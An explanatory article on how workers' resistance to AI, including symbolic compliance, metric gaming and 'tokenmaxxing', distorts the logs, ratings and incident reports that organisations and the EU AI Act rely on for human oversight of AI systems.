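# Worker Resistance and Sabotage in the Human Oversight of AI

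## What AI oversight needs from workers

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a deployed AI system and have the power to question, correct or stop it. Organisations usually give the job to employees who know the work that the system does or assists, such as doctors or caseworkers. These employees use the system, check its outputs, correct some of them and report failures. This work produces oversight data, meaning the usage logs, review decisions, labels and incident reports that the organisation uses to judge the system. Some of these employees distrust the system or expect to lose their jobs to it. If they act on those feelings, for example by ignoring the system or only pretending to check it, they also change the oversight data. Managers, engineers and regulators who see only the data may then draw the wrong conclusion about the AI.

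An invented example shows this dependence. A public agency pays housing benefit, and an AI system reads each application and recommends approval, refusal or a fraud investigation. A claims handler makes the final decision. She starts by typing in the applicant's income, rent and household size, because the scanner cannot read half the documents. The software logs when she opens the recommendation and how long it stays on her screen. In this case the system recommends refusal. She thinks that is wrong, so she changes it to approval and picks a reason from a drop-down menu. She then clicks "no" to the question of whether the recommendation was correct. If she keeps seeing the same odd refusal for people with two part-time jobs, she may also report the pattern to the technical team.

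That takes perhaps ten minutes, and a surprising number of people will rely on it, though hardly any of them will ever reopen the claim. Her team leader checks the usage log to see whether staff have taken to the new tool. The agency's quality team counts how often handlers change a recommendation, and treats a falling count as a good sign. The company that built the system collects the "yes" and "no" clicks and trains the next version on them. The director puts all of this into the paper used to decide whether the agency renews the contract.

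### The records and what they are for

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more strictly than everyday usage does, as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor the system and intervene. They succeed to the extent that they make harm less likely and less severe. The paper also divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers look across many cases for problems such as drift (a model's performance changing over time) and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties, for instance by using patient reports to order retraining.

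The claims handler works in the real-time layer. People in the systemic and compliance layers work mostly from the records that she and her colleagues leave, so a distortion in her records reaches them with nothing to identify it. The table lists the main kinds of oversight data, what an organisation hopes to learn from each, and what must be true of the workers for that conclusion to be valid.

| Record | What the organisation hopes to learn about the AI | What this takes from workers |
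|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Whether the system helps, and with which tasks | They open it in order to use it, and do not use something else instead |
| Failure and incident reports | Where it breaks, and how badly | They notice failures and bother to report them |
| Inputs | Whether it receives the kind of cases it was built for | They enter the facts as they find them |
| Demonstrations, labels and ratings | What a right answer looks like, for testing and retraining | They do the task, or judge the output, as well as they can |
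| Review decisions | How often its outputs are wrong | They look at the case before they agree or disagree |

A demonstration is a recording of a worker doing the task, which engineers use to train a system to imitate it. A label is a worker's statement of the right answer for one item, like the handler's click on "no". Usage logs also miss shadow AI, the AI tools that people use at work without their employer's approval. An agency with an almost empty log could conclude that its staff dislike AI, while half of them paste claims into a chatbot on their phones.

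### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires several of these records. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists the tools that employers use to manage workers and some that govern access to essential services as high-risk, so the housing-benefit system would very likely qualify. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, here the agency, which uses it.

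Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime, which should help people spot risks and monitor the systems in use. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 of the AI Act treats human oversight largely as a design duty. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the article for concentrating on providers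 and so doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls most of that context. For example, an agency using the system decides how many claims a handler must close, whatever warnings the provider puts on the screen.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's other duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system in use and, if the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

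Neither article deals with whether the overseer wants to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a problem), self-control (not being drunk or exhausted, for example) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). Competence, training and authority contribute a lot to the first two. The legislators explicitly addressed people who trust the machine too much in Article 14, but wrote nothing comparable about people who would be glad to see it fail.

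Two further articles cover how the information leaves the workplace. Under Article 72, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's guide to the Act, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and deployers may supply those data. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, as soon as they establish that the AI caused the incident or reasonably may have, with an outer limit of 15 days in the ordinary case. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the deployer, and the law firm Freshfields notes that 24 hours without an answer is enough for this to happen. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These deadlines are tight,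 but they start to run only when somebody notices that something has gone wrong, and a claims handler is often the first person in a position to notice.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the part that contains Articles 12, 14 and 26. These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready after the drafting bodies had missed two deadlines. The rules will apply to systems already in use on those dates only after a significant change to their design, but systems intended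 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The housing-benefit agency could therefore run an unchanged system for more than three years from now before the oversight duties apply to it.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so they apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Their effect until the postponed rules apply is unclear, because they bind providers of high-risk systems, and almost all the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were postponed. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance and template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

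### Resistance and its lookalikes

Resistance is any deliberate act by which workers oppose or evade an AI system or the way their employer uses it. It can be open, as when a handler tells her manager that she won't use the tool and explains why. Nobody will misread her empty usage log. Covert resistance, however, spoils the data, and it takes several forms.

Gaming means changing behaviour or inputs to get a better result from a system or metric without making the change it exists to reward. For example, a handler who discovers that any gap in an applicant's rental history triggers a fraud investigation, and an afternoon of paperwork for her, might start filling the gaps with plausible dates. In symbolic compliance, a worker appears to use or follow a system while working as before. A handler might decide from the paper file, then open the recommendation for a few seconds so that the log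 records that she opened it. Sabotage means deliberately making an AI system, its data or its measured performance worse. A handler commits sabotage if she marks good recommendations as wrong in the hope that the agency will give up on the tool. Inventing rental dates also makes the data worse, but the handler who does it is only trying to avoid the paperwork.

Two other terms describe what a worker does without implying a motive. An override is a decision to reject or change an AI output. The agency employs the handler to override the AI when it is wrong, so an override is not suspicious in itself. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without checking them, which people do for many different reasons.

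Suppose the log shows that a handler approved forty recommendations in ten minutes. She may be complying symbolically, or she may trust the system so completely that she no longer reads the files, which is automation bias. She may not have been trained to recognise a bad recommendation, or her target may allow only fifteen seconds for each claim. The claims may also have been easy and the AI right about all of them. Faas and colleagues set a similar pace in a study, giving people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Under that kind of pressure, a conscientious reviewer and an indifferent one may well leave similar logs.

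These cases differ in what the worker knew and what she was trying to do. Someone who makes an honest mistake is trying to get it right. Someone without the skill is also trying, but can't tell good from bad; in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she lacks epistemic access. With automation bias, the worker gradually checks less because the machine seems reliable. In symbolic compliance, the worker never tried to check, often because she thinks the machine is no good. A great deal of trust and none at all can therefore produce the same record, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. Training helps the unskilled reviewer, and a warning about over-reliance might help the trusting one. That warning won't change anything for a handler who already thinks the system is useless.

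Intent also affects what happens when an organisation pools its data. If a hundred handlers rate recommendations from one to ten and their mistakes are independent, some will be a point too generous and others a point too harsh, and the average will be about right. If all hundred fear for their jobs and rate a point too low, the average will also be a point too low, and adding more handlers who do the same won't correct it. This is directed error, which leans one way because the people who make it share a motive. A lean in the data doesn't prove a motive, however, because automation bias also skews ratings, unintentionally, towards agreement with the machine.

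A quality team can measure how carefully reviewers check by mixing seeded cases, which are test items with known right answers, into their ordinary work. If a claims handler approves a claim in which the team planted an error, the team knows that she missed it, but not whether she was tired, trusting, badly trained or fed up.

### Older versions of the problem

Employers were reading misleading records long before they had AI. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", complained in 1911 that workers deliberately worked slowly, which he called soldiering. He blamed some of it on laziness but most of it on calculation. Men on piece rates had learned that when they produced more, the employer cut the rate, so they agreed to work slowly, partly to keep the employer from finding out how fast the job could go.

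The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop and published a study of it in 1952. On jobs with a generous piece rate, the operators stopped at an unofficial ceiling because they expected management to cut the rate if anyone earned much more. On jobs with a poor rate, they gave up on the bonus and worked slowly for the guaranteed hourly wage. A manager who studied the shop's production figures would have learned how much the men had decided to make, not how much they and their machines could make.

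*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) is the best-known attempt to extend this line of research to software. It starts from labour process theory, in which employers try to get as much value as they can out of the work they pay for and workers defend their autonomy. In this theory, employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. The paper finds that algorithms give employers two ways to do each. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending what to do next. They evaluate workers by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. Researchers call this use of software algorithmic management, a term which the review essay *Algorithmic Management* traces to a 2015 study of ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft.

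Kellogg and colleagues call workers' new tactics of resistance "algoactivism". The term covers individual workarounds, organising on platforms, public argument over how people describe these systems, and action through the law. The older tactics they list are just as relevant here. Citing Roy among others, they describe how workers under machine-paced production broke equipment, stole time and collectively withheld effort. Workers under bureaucratic rules turned to cynicism, workarounds and "pro forma compliance", which closely resembles the handler keeping the recommendation open for a few seconds.

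The framework has limits when applied to claims offices and hospitals. *Algorithmic Management* points out that field research outside platform work has stayed largely in warehouses, and that scholars have tended to generalise from single cases. The framework also describes software that manages workers, whereas the handler monitors the software. In practice, the same system often manages the handler and is monitored by her. The agency can use the same log to judge the AI and to rate the handler, and a high override rate may make her look slow or stubborn. Once she suspects this, she has a reason to agree with the AI's recommendation even when it is wrong, much as Roy's operators had a reason to stop at the ceiling.

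## How common resistance is and what drives it

Roy learned about the operators' limit on output by working beside them. Most of the evidence on resistance to AI comes from surveys of workers, and companies that sell software or business advice paid for most of those surveys. The share of workers who said they resisted AI ranges from about one in ten to nearly four in five, largely because the sponsors asked about different things.

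In a survey by Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to large businesses, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of those in Generation Z. Journalists have seized on this result, but the survey counted much more than deliberate damage as sabotage.

### What Writer counted as sabotage

Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 top executives between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Writer's examples of sabotage were entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. IT Pro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* also lists opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. A claims handler who pastes a letter into her favourite chatbot because it writes better than the agency's tool could therefore count as a saboteur, even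 though she is not trying to make AI fail.

Writer's announcement doesn't give the share for each act, but the previous edition gives some of these figures. According to Workplace Intelligence's *AI Adoption Study* (2025), the two firms surveyed 800 American employees and 800 executives in November and December 2024, and 31% of the employees admitted to sabotage. Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) breaks the acts down as follows.

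| What employees admitted | Share | Likely effect on oversight data |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Work disappears from the employer's logs |
| Using AI tools that the employer does not permit | 20% | Work disappears from the employer's logs |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | An incident report is missing |
| Tampering with performance metrics so that AI seems to underperform; deliberately generating low-quality outputs; refusing AI tools or outputs; refusing AI training | "1 out of 10", given once for all four acts | False records from the first two acts, missing records from the refusals |

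Only the tampering and the deliberately bad output are sabotage in the strict sense. Writer's sentence could mean that one in ten employees admitted to each of the four acts, or that one in ten admitted to at least one of them. Either way, at most about a tenth of the employees, or some 80 people, admitted to tampering with metrics. The number could be much smaller if that tenth includes people who only skipped the training.

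The Star's *Survey* gave newspaper readers a more alarming version. It said these workers had taken "dramatic actions", and mentioned the tampering and the bad output but neither kind of refusal. Accounts of the 2026 edition differ on what the bad output was. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) described poor work that employees produced on purpose to make AI look less effective, while Futurism described employees who knowingly used low-quality AI output without fixing it. The difference matters for judging the AI, because employees who pass on bad output leave uncorrected a mistake the AI did make, whereas those who produce it on purpose add one the AI would not otherwise have made.

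The totals are also odd. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. That is more than the 29% who admitted to sabotage, although this act is the first example of sabotage on Writer's list. Some of these people evidently did not think they were sabotaging anything. In the 2025 edition, 90% of employees were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI. If 31% were saboteurs, at least 21% of employees were both, so at least two-thirds of the saboteurs were optimistic, which would be unusual for people who wanted the technology to fail.

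The two editions also do not show a trend. Sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for groups of this size, and the second survey added respondents outside the United States. (Writer's press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries among the places surveyed, while Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) omits them and lists Australia.) The figures for young workers do not show a trend either, because the 2025 report gives the same 41% for Generation Z alone and for Generation Z and millennials combined.

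Both surveys by Writer and Workplace Intelligence accepted only employees who already used generative AI at work. This probably lowers the figure, because it excludes anyone who refuses to use it at all. It also makes respondents more likely to have a favourite chatbot of their own.

### What other surveys add

Other survey sponsors have asked about resistance in plainer words, or about pretending. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported results from Software Finder, a site that helps businesses choose software. A later article, *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), covered a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other applications. *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) gave figures from Gartner, a research and advisory company. *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요* ("I pretend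 I can't use AI"; Lee, 2026) described a survey of call-centre staff at South Korea's National Health Insurance Service. The institute behind the survey published the results in a report that also set out what trade unions should do about AI.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software Finder, June 2026 | 1,005 employed Americans | 50% actively resist new AI tools; 13% have faked using AI |
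| WalkMe, published August 2026 | 2,037 working Americans | 28.3% have pretended to know AI in a meeting |
| Gartner, reported October 2026 | 11,838 workers in 40 countries | 47% of those expected to use AI actively resist it |
| Korean call centre, published December 2025 | 169 union members | 78.1% tend to refuse the employer's demands to use AI |

The 13% is the most useful number in the table for human oversight. Software Finder defined faking as appearing to use a tool while doing the task manually, which is symbolic compliance. Each worker who faked use may have left a usage record for work that the AI did not do. Only 6% of respondents believed that their managers accurately understood how often employees used the tools. Workers have good reason to fake use. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and 77% said that those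 who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. Some companies rank their staff on leaderboards by how much AI they use.

WalkMe also measured how many workers pretend to know more than they do. The share who had done so in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, which WalkMe attributed to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. Although pretending is not a form of resistance, it affects oversight because an organisation has to know which of its reviewers can recognise a bad output. In the same survey, 45% of Generation Z workers admitted to exaggerating their AI skills, and 31% of that generation said that doing so had caused a real problem at work, such as a mistake or a bad decision. *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) cites a similar result from Canada, where nearly one in three workers admitted to exaggerating.

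The Korean result can't be generalised to all workers, because it comes from union members in one organisation, 88.8% of whom expected AI to eliminate their jobs. They also had little reason to hide a refusal in a survey meant to inform union policy. But the result does show how concentrated resistance can be. A national average of 10% or 30% is a poor guide for an employer introducing an AI system into a team where nearly everyone opposes it.

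These figures could be too high or too low. The commercial sponsors benefit from finding a problem that their products solve. Writer, for example, sells companies an AI platform under the IT department's control, so high rates of unapproved use help its sales pitch, and its 2025 report includes boxes promoting "the Writer advantage". But workers who covertly damage metrics have good reason not to admit it, even in a survey. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. They also count people rather than false entries, so if a tenth of employees have tampered with a metric at some point, the share of false entries in any particular log could be close to zero or alarmingly high.

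### Gartner's two diagnoses

Gartner has argued both that resistance is a misleading explanation for disappointing AI projects and that it is a serious risk to them. Gartner (2025) reported in December that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It rejected the view, common among executives, that AI had added little value because workers resisted it, and argued that the root problem was often executives who rushed the technology in without considering the consequences for staff. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, Gartner also found that 37% did not use AI that was available to them because their co-workers weren't using it, which seems more like ordinary office habit than resistance. Gartner addressed these findings to heads of human resources and recommended giving them a larger role in AI decisions, so it had a commercial interest in its diagnosis too.

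By November 2026 it was warning companies about "AI sabotage". According to Lee, Gartner predicted that because of employee resistance, companies would fail to recover about half of the money they invest in AI by 2028. Its report describes three kinds of behaviour:

- Employees pretend to go along with AI and to be bad at using it, while they carry on working as before.
- Employees secretly use personal AI tools that the company has not approved.
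- Employees distort their instructions to the AI, or leave out data that it needs, so that its results get worse.

A handler who pretends to be clumsy with AI is also complying only symbolically, but a manager who believes her will send her on a course, and nothing in her records will contradict that belief. Bad instructions and missing data damage oversight data most directly, because they cause the AI to make real errors. If the log omits the cause, those errors will look like the system's own.

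Secret use of other tools doesn't fit well with these two. In Writer's 2025 survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employers didn't provide the ones they wanted. They are avoiding the employer's system, but it would be strange to call them opponents of AI. Gartner's list also omits workers who tell their managers they won't use a tool and those who notice a failure but don't report it, such as the 16% in Writer's survey who had not reported a security leak.

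The two diagnoses fit together if rushed deployment causes much of the resistance. Gartner's own explanation in 2026 suggests that it does, citing job insecurity, a threatened professional identity and distrust of the company's AI strategy. The same person can also feel both excitement and fear, since a tool that works well is a more credible replacement for a worker. Lee cites a union survey of 1,078 workers in South Korea's games industry, published in April 2026, in which 80.3% said that AI had made their work more efficient and 77.3% felt insecure in their jobs because of it, so at least 57% gave both answers.

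### Why workers resist

Veronika Cieslak and Carmen Valor reviewed 63 studies of resistance to digital technology in 2025 and argued that workers weigh much more than whether a tool is useful and easy to use, the focus of most theories of technology adoption. *When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains their argument that a new system can also threaten employees' job prospects, professional identity, autonomy and relationships with colleagues. Cieslak and Valor describe four routes to resistance. A system can burden workers by adding work before it saves any, diminish them by reducing the value of their skill or status, disempower them by taking away control, or isolate them by cutting their contact with colleagues. They drew this framework from earlier studies, and it does not predict what any individual will do.

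Writer's surveys give a rough idea of how often workers report such motives. The 2025 edition asked employees who admitted to sabotage why they were "working against" their company's AI strategy. Respondents gave about two reasons each. A third said that AI diminished their value or creativity. Fear for their jobs, security problems and low-quality tools each got 28%, followed by extra workload (24%), a badly executed strategy (22%) and the belief that AI is biased and unethical (20%). "I don't like change" came last, at 17%.

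In 2026, the self-described saboteurs most often cited fear for their jobs (30%), followed by security (28%), and lost value and poor strategy (26% each). The change in the top reason is within sampling error, because each question went to only a few hundred people. About 70% of them did not choose fear for their jobs, although headlines about the survey focused on it. The share was higher in Software Finder's survey, where 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back.

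**Fear of replacement** has a basis in what employers are doing. In Writer's 2026 survey, 69% of executives said their company was laying people off because of AI. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner research indicating that companies fund many AI projects by cutting staff. The threat is greatest for employees asked to teach the system. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that companies want employees to put their expertise into a shared "company brain". He said that a team of ten might then shrink to three, and that for the employee, building it is like "putting a sword on your neck".

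Research on knowledge hiding suggests how people respond to such requests. Catherine Connelly and colleagues, who introduced the concept in 2012, defined it as deliberately withholding knowledge that someone else has asked for. One form is "playing dumb", which closely resembles the feigned clumsiness in Gartner's report. In a 2016 study, Alexander Serenko and Nick Bontis surveyed employees of North American credit unions and found that job insecurity encouraged them to hide knowledge. Both studies concern knowledge hidden from colleagues, and workers seem, if anything, to have more reason to hide it from an AI system that could take over their jobs.

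**Loss of skill and standing** can hurt people who expect to keep their jobs. A claims handler with twenty years of experience may be respected for deciding difficult claims, and she loses some of that respect if a newcomer with the software can decide them too. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of workers' reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. When insurance claims adjusters mentioned AI, 98% of what they wrote about it was negative, while people in leadership roles were largely positive. People who post reviews are not a random sample, and the adjusters may have had several complaints about AI. Merchant argues that power explains the difference, because executives can choose how to use AI and rarely suffer for its errors, whereas office workers must answer for work they produce with tools imposed on them.

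**Extra workload** is a simpler cause of resistance. Half of WalkMe's respondents had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand, and only 24.6% said that AI works on the first try. During a transition, employees may also have to enter the same information into both the old and new systems while meeting their usual targets. Even employees who want the new system to succeed can end up avoiding it when they are busy.

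**Distrust of management** is about the employer's intentions more than the software. In Software Finder's survey, only 16% of workers believed their company was adopting AI for real business value rather than because of hype or competitive pressure. The doubters may be right, since three-quarters of the executives Writer surveyed in 2026 said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for internal guidance. Training won't do much to reduce this distrust. Gartner says standard software training does not build trust, CFO Dive reports.

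**Tools that work badly** are the most straightforward cause. Charles Radclyffe, founder of a software company, told IT Pro that what people call sabotage is often a rational response to how employers introduce AI. Radclyffe argued that if staff avoid a tool, either it isn't fit for purpose or the incentives are wrong. These problems explain a good deal of avoidance and unapproved use, but they can't explain deliberate tampering with metrics.

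### Which motives bias the data

These surveys don't connect workers' motives with the records they leave, but incentives make some connections much more likely than others. A handler who avoids a tool because it works badly would have less reason to avoid it if it improved, and one who finds it slow would probably return once it saved her time. Until then, both leave gaps in the usage log, and any complaints they make about the tool are likely to be accurate.

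Fear of replacement doesn't fade in this way, because each improvement makes the threat more credible. Every worker who has this fear benefits when the AI looks worse than it is. This shared motive is likely to produce directed error, with workers all rating the AI a little too low, leaving its mistakes uncorrected, and not telling the engineers about their rules of thumb. The fear can also distort different records in opposite directions. If the employer threatens to dismiss people who don't use AI, the same handler has a reason to open the tool constantly and a reason to rate it badly. The handler's director would then conclude that the system is popular but performs poorly, and both conclusions might be wrong.

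Wounded professional pride probably lasts too, though its effects should be narrower. An expert has little to prove on routine claims, so she is more likely to mark the AI down on difficult ones, where her own judgement is at stake. She is also most likely to be right on those, so her employer can't simply discount her objections.

The effect of distrust depends on what workers think the employer will do with the data. Workers who merely consider the employer's strategy foolish may ignore the tool. Those who believe managers will use the records against them have a reason to stay silent about failures and to move their work into tools the employer can't see. Overwork doesn't give anyone a stake in the AI's reputation, but it can bias review decisions towards approval if agreeing is the quickest way to finish a case. That bias should shrink when the workload falls.

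Even plain non-use can distort the record of how well a tool works, because if sceptics stay away, the remaining records come from people who like it and may make it look better than it would if everyone used it. But an agency can see that twelve of its forty handlers never open the system, and ask them why. If those twelve instead open it every morning and quietly mark down its good recommendations, all forty appear in the log as active users, and the false ratings make the AI look mediocre.

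## Records of use and reports of failure

Software automatically adds a line to the usage log each time the claims handler opens a recommendation. Tools built on language models usually also count tokens, the pieces of text (about three-quarters of a word each) that these models read and write, because the companies that sell the models charge by the token. Managers can therefore get a daily total for every employee without asking anyone.

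Reporting an AI failure usually depends on a person. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between a failure and a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. A report to the handler's own technical team faces the first few of these filters. The losses compound, so if each filter let through half of the failures that reached it, only one in sixteen would get through four filters.

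An organisation calculates an AI's failure rate by dividing the number of reported failures by the number of uses. Pressure on workers can easily inflate the number of uses, and workers' silence lowers the number of reported failures, so either one makes the AI look more reliable than it is.

### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, several large technology companies treated heavy token use as the sign of a good employee, and their staff responded by using as many tokens as they could, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". In the most famous case, a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

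Total use on the dashboard passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of the 85,000 employees. The top user alone used 281 billion, 400 times the average, at a possible cost of more than $1.4 million. The total was therefore a poor measure of how many employees were using AI for anything useful. Some had left AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, running for hours to raise their token counts.

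Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quoted Meta engineers who said that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Colleagues could look up their prompts, which made this obvious. Meta therefore had evidence in the prompts that its usage figures were inflated, but the leaderboard showed only the totals. One long-serving engineer suspected that the company really wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, in which case much of the data it collected was filler.

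Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their usage on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were running needless tasks to raise their scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*, some did so with MeshClaw, an in-house platform whose agents can sort email and start code deployments. Amazon had said the statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the numbers anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

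*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) described the Amazon employees as "more resistant" than tokenmaxxers elsewhere. The motives the employees gave don't really support this. They used more AI because they felt pressure to use it. Any resistance was to the usage target, since nobody who wanted the technology to fail would choose to make it look so popular.

A Microsoft engineer described the same motive to Gergely. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security and did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI". So the engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody intended to develop, and gave it jobs that would have been much faster to do by hand. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend on AI tools, and another tool let them look up any colleague's spending.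 Many worked out the average and spent slightly more. If enough people do that, the average rises and everyone has to spend more to stay above it.

### How the companies backed down

Meta's leaderboard disappeared two days after The Information revealed it. A message on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Amazon closed its own leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. In *‘We may be flying blind’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Amazon's statement that KiroRank was only a beta version that some employees had used. According to 404 Media, Amazon's internal announcement said that the leaderboard had met its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it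 with pointless tasks* quotes senior vice president Dave Treadwell's message to staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

By August, according to LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), Microsoft and Uber had backed away too. The use of tokens as a measure has lasted longer than the leaderboards, however. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% said this was a poor guide to its real value. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what an engineer's token spending measures, cites later reports that Meta had reduced the role of token use in employee evaluations and that an Amazon memo had told engineers to be more selective about using AI.

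Cost probably did more to end tokenmaxxing than concern about data quality. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). Companies that buy tokens are eventually billed for unnecessary use. A housing-benefit agency may get no such warning when a handler opens recommendations without reading them, because this adds almost nothing to its costs.

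### Goodhart's law

Tokenmaxxing is an example of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975.

The law applies only when there is an easier way to raise the measure than doing what it is supposed to reflect. Before anyone rewarded token use, it was a reasonable sign of who had found work for AI, since people had little other reason to use tokens. Once a high count could protect someone's job, an engineer with no such work could raise their count by leaving an agent running overnight. Managers could not then tell how much of the total came from useful work and how much from anxiety. Companies had made this mistake before. An analyst quoted by SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, said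 that IBM spent decades judging engineers by how many lines of code they wrote, and got bloated software.

A measure can become a target without any official decision. Amazon said that its usage figures would not affect evaluations, but some staff did not believe this and gamed the figures, which made the data unreliable.

*When Less Is More* (2026) provides firmer evidence than the anecdotes from technology companies. It studies a medical-device company that gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production. Few used it, so the company required at least 200 queries a month and fined those who fell short. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. They also left much of this use until late in the period. Their totals would have varied more if they had used the assistant only as their work required, so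 the paper concludes that gaming was substantial.

The mandate did bring many more employees to the tool, since only 14.8% had ever submitted a query before it. *When Less Is More* accepts that a little gaming may be tolerable if it gets people past the effort of learning something new. When the company later lowered the target, the volume of use fell and the mix of uses changed. A company in this position can fairly conclude from its log that most staff have tried the assistant, but not that they find it useful. A reluctant employee's 200 queries a month might even make it harder to see that the employee doesn't find it useful.

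### What filler does to a failure rate

Suppose the housing-benefit agency's handlers use their AI system 10,000 times in a month for real work. It fails 50 times, and they report every failure. The failure rate is 5 per 1,000 uses.

The director then sets a usage target. The handlers do the same real work as before, and add 15,000 filler uses by asking the system to assess claims they have already closed. Nobody needs these answers, so nobody checks them or reports their errors. The log now contains 25,000 uses and 50 failures, or 2 per 1,000. The recorded failure rate has fallen by 60% even though the AI has not changed.

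As long as filler adds no recorded failures, the general rule is simple:

recorded failure rate = real failure rate × share of uses that are real

Here the share is 10,000 out of 25,000, or 40%, and 40% of 5 is 2. The agency could reverse the calculation if it knew the share, but the log doesn't distinguish filler uses from real ones.

Filler can also hide a real decline in performance. If an update made the system fail two and a half times as often, it would fail 125 times in the 10,000 real uses. With the filler included, the recorded rate would be 125 in 25,000, or 5 per 1,000. The agency recorded the same rate before the target, so a manager comparing the two months would conclude that nothing had changed.

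The error can go the other way if software records failures automatically. The Microsoft engineer who gave the AI unsuitable jobs told Gergely they would then "watch it fail", and a system that logged every failed job would count those failures. Filler that is harder than ordinary work would make the AI look worse. The press reports on tokenmaxxing contain no failure rates, so they don't show whether the practice made any company's AI look better or worse than it was, or by how much.

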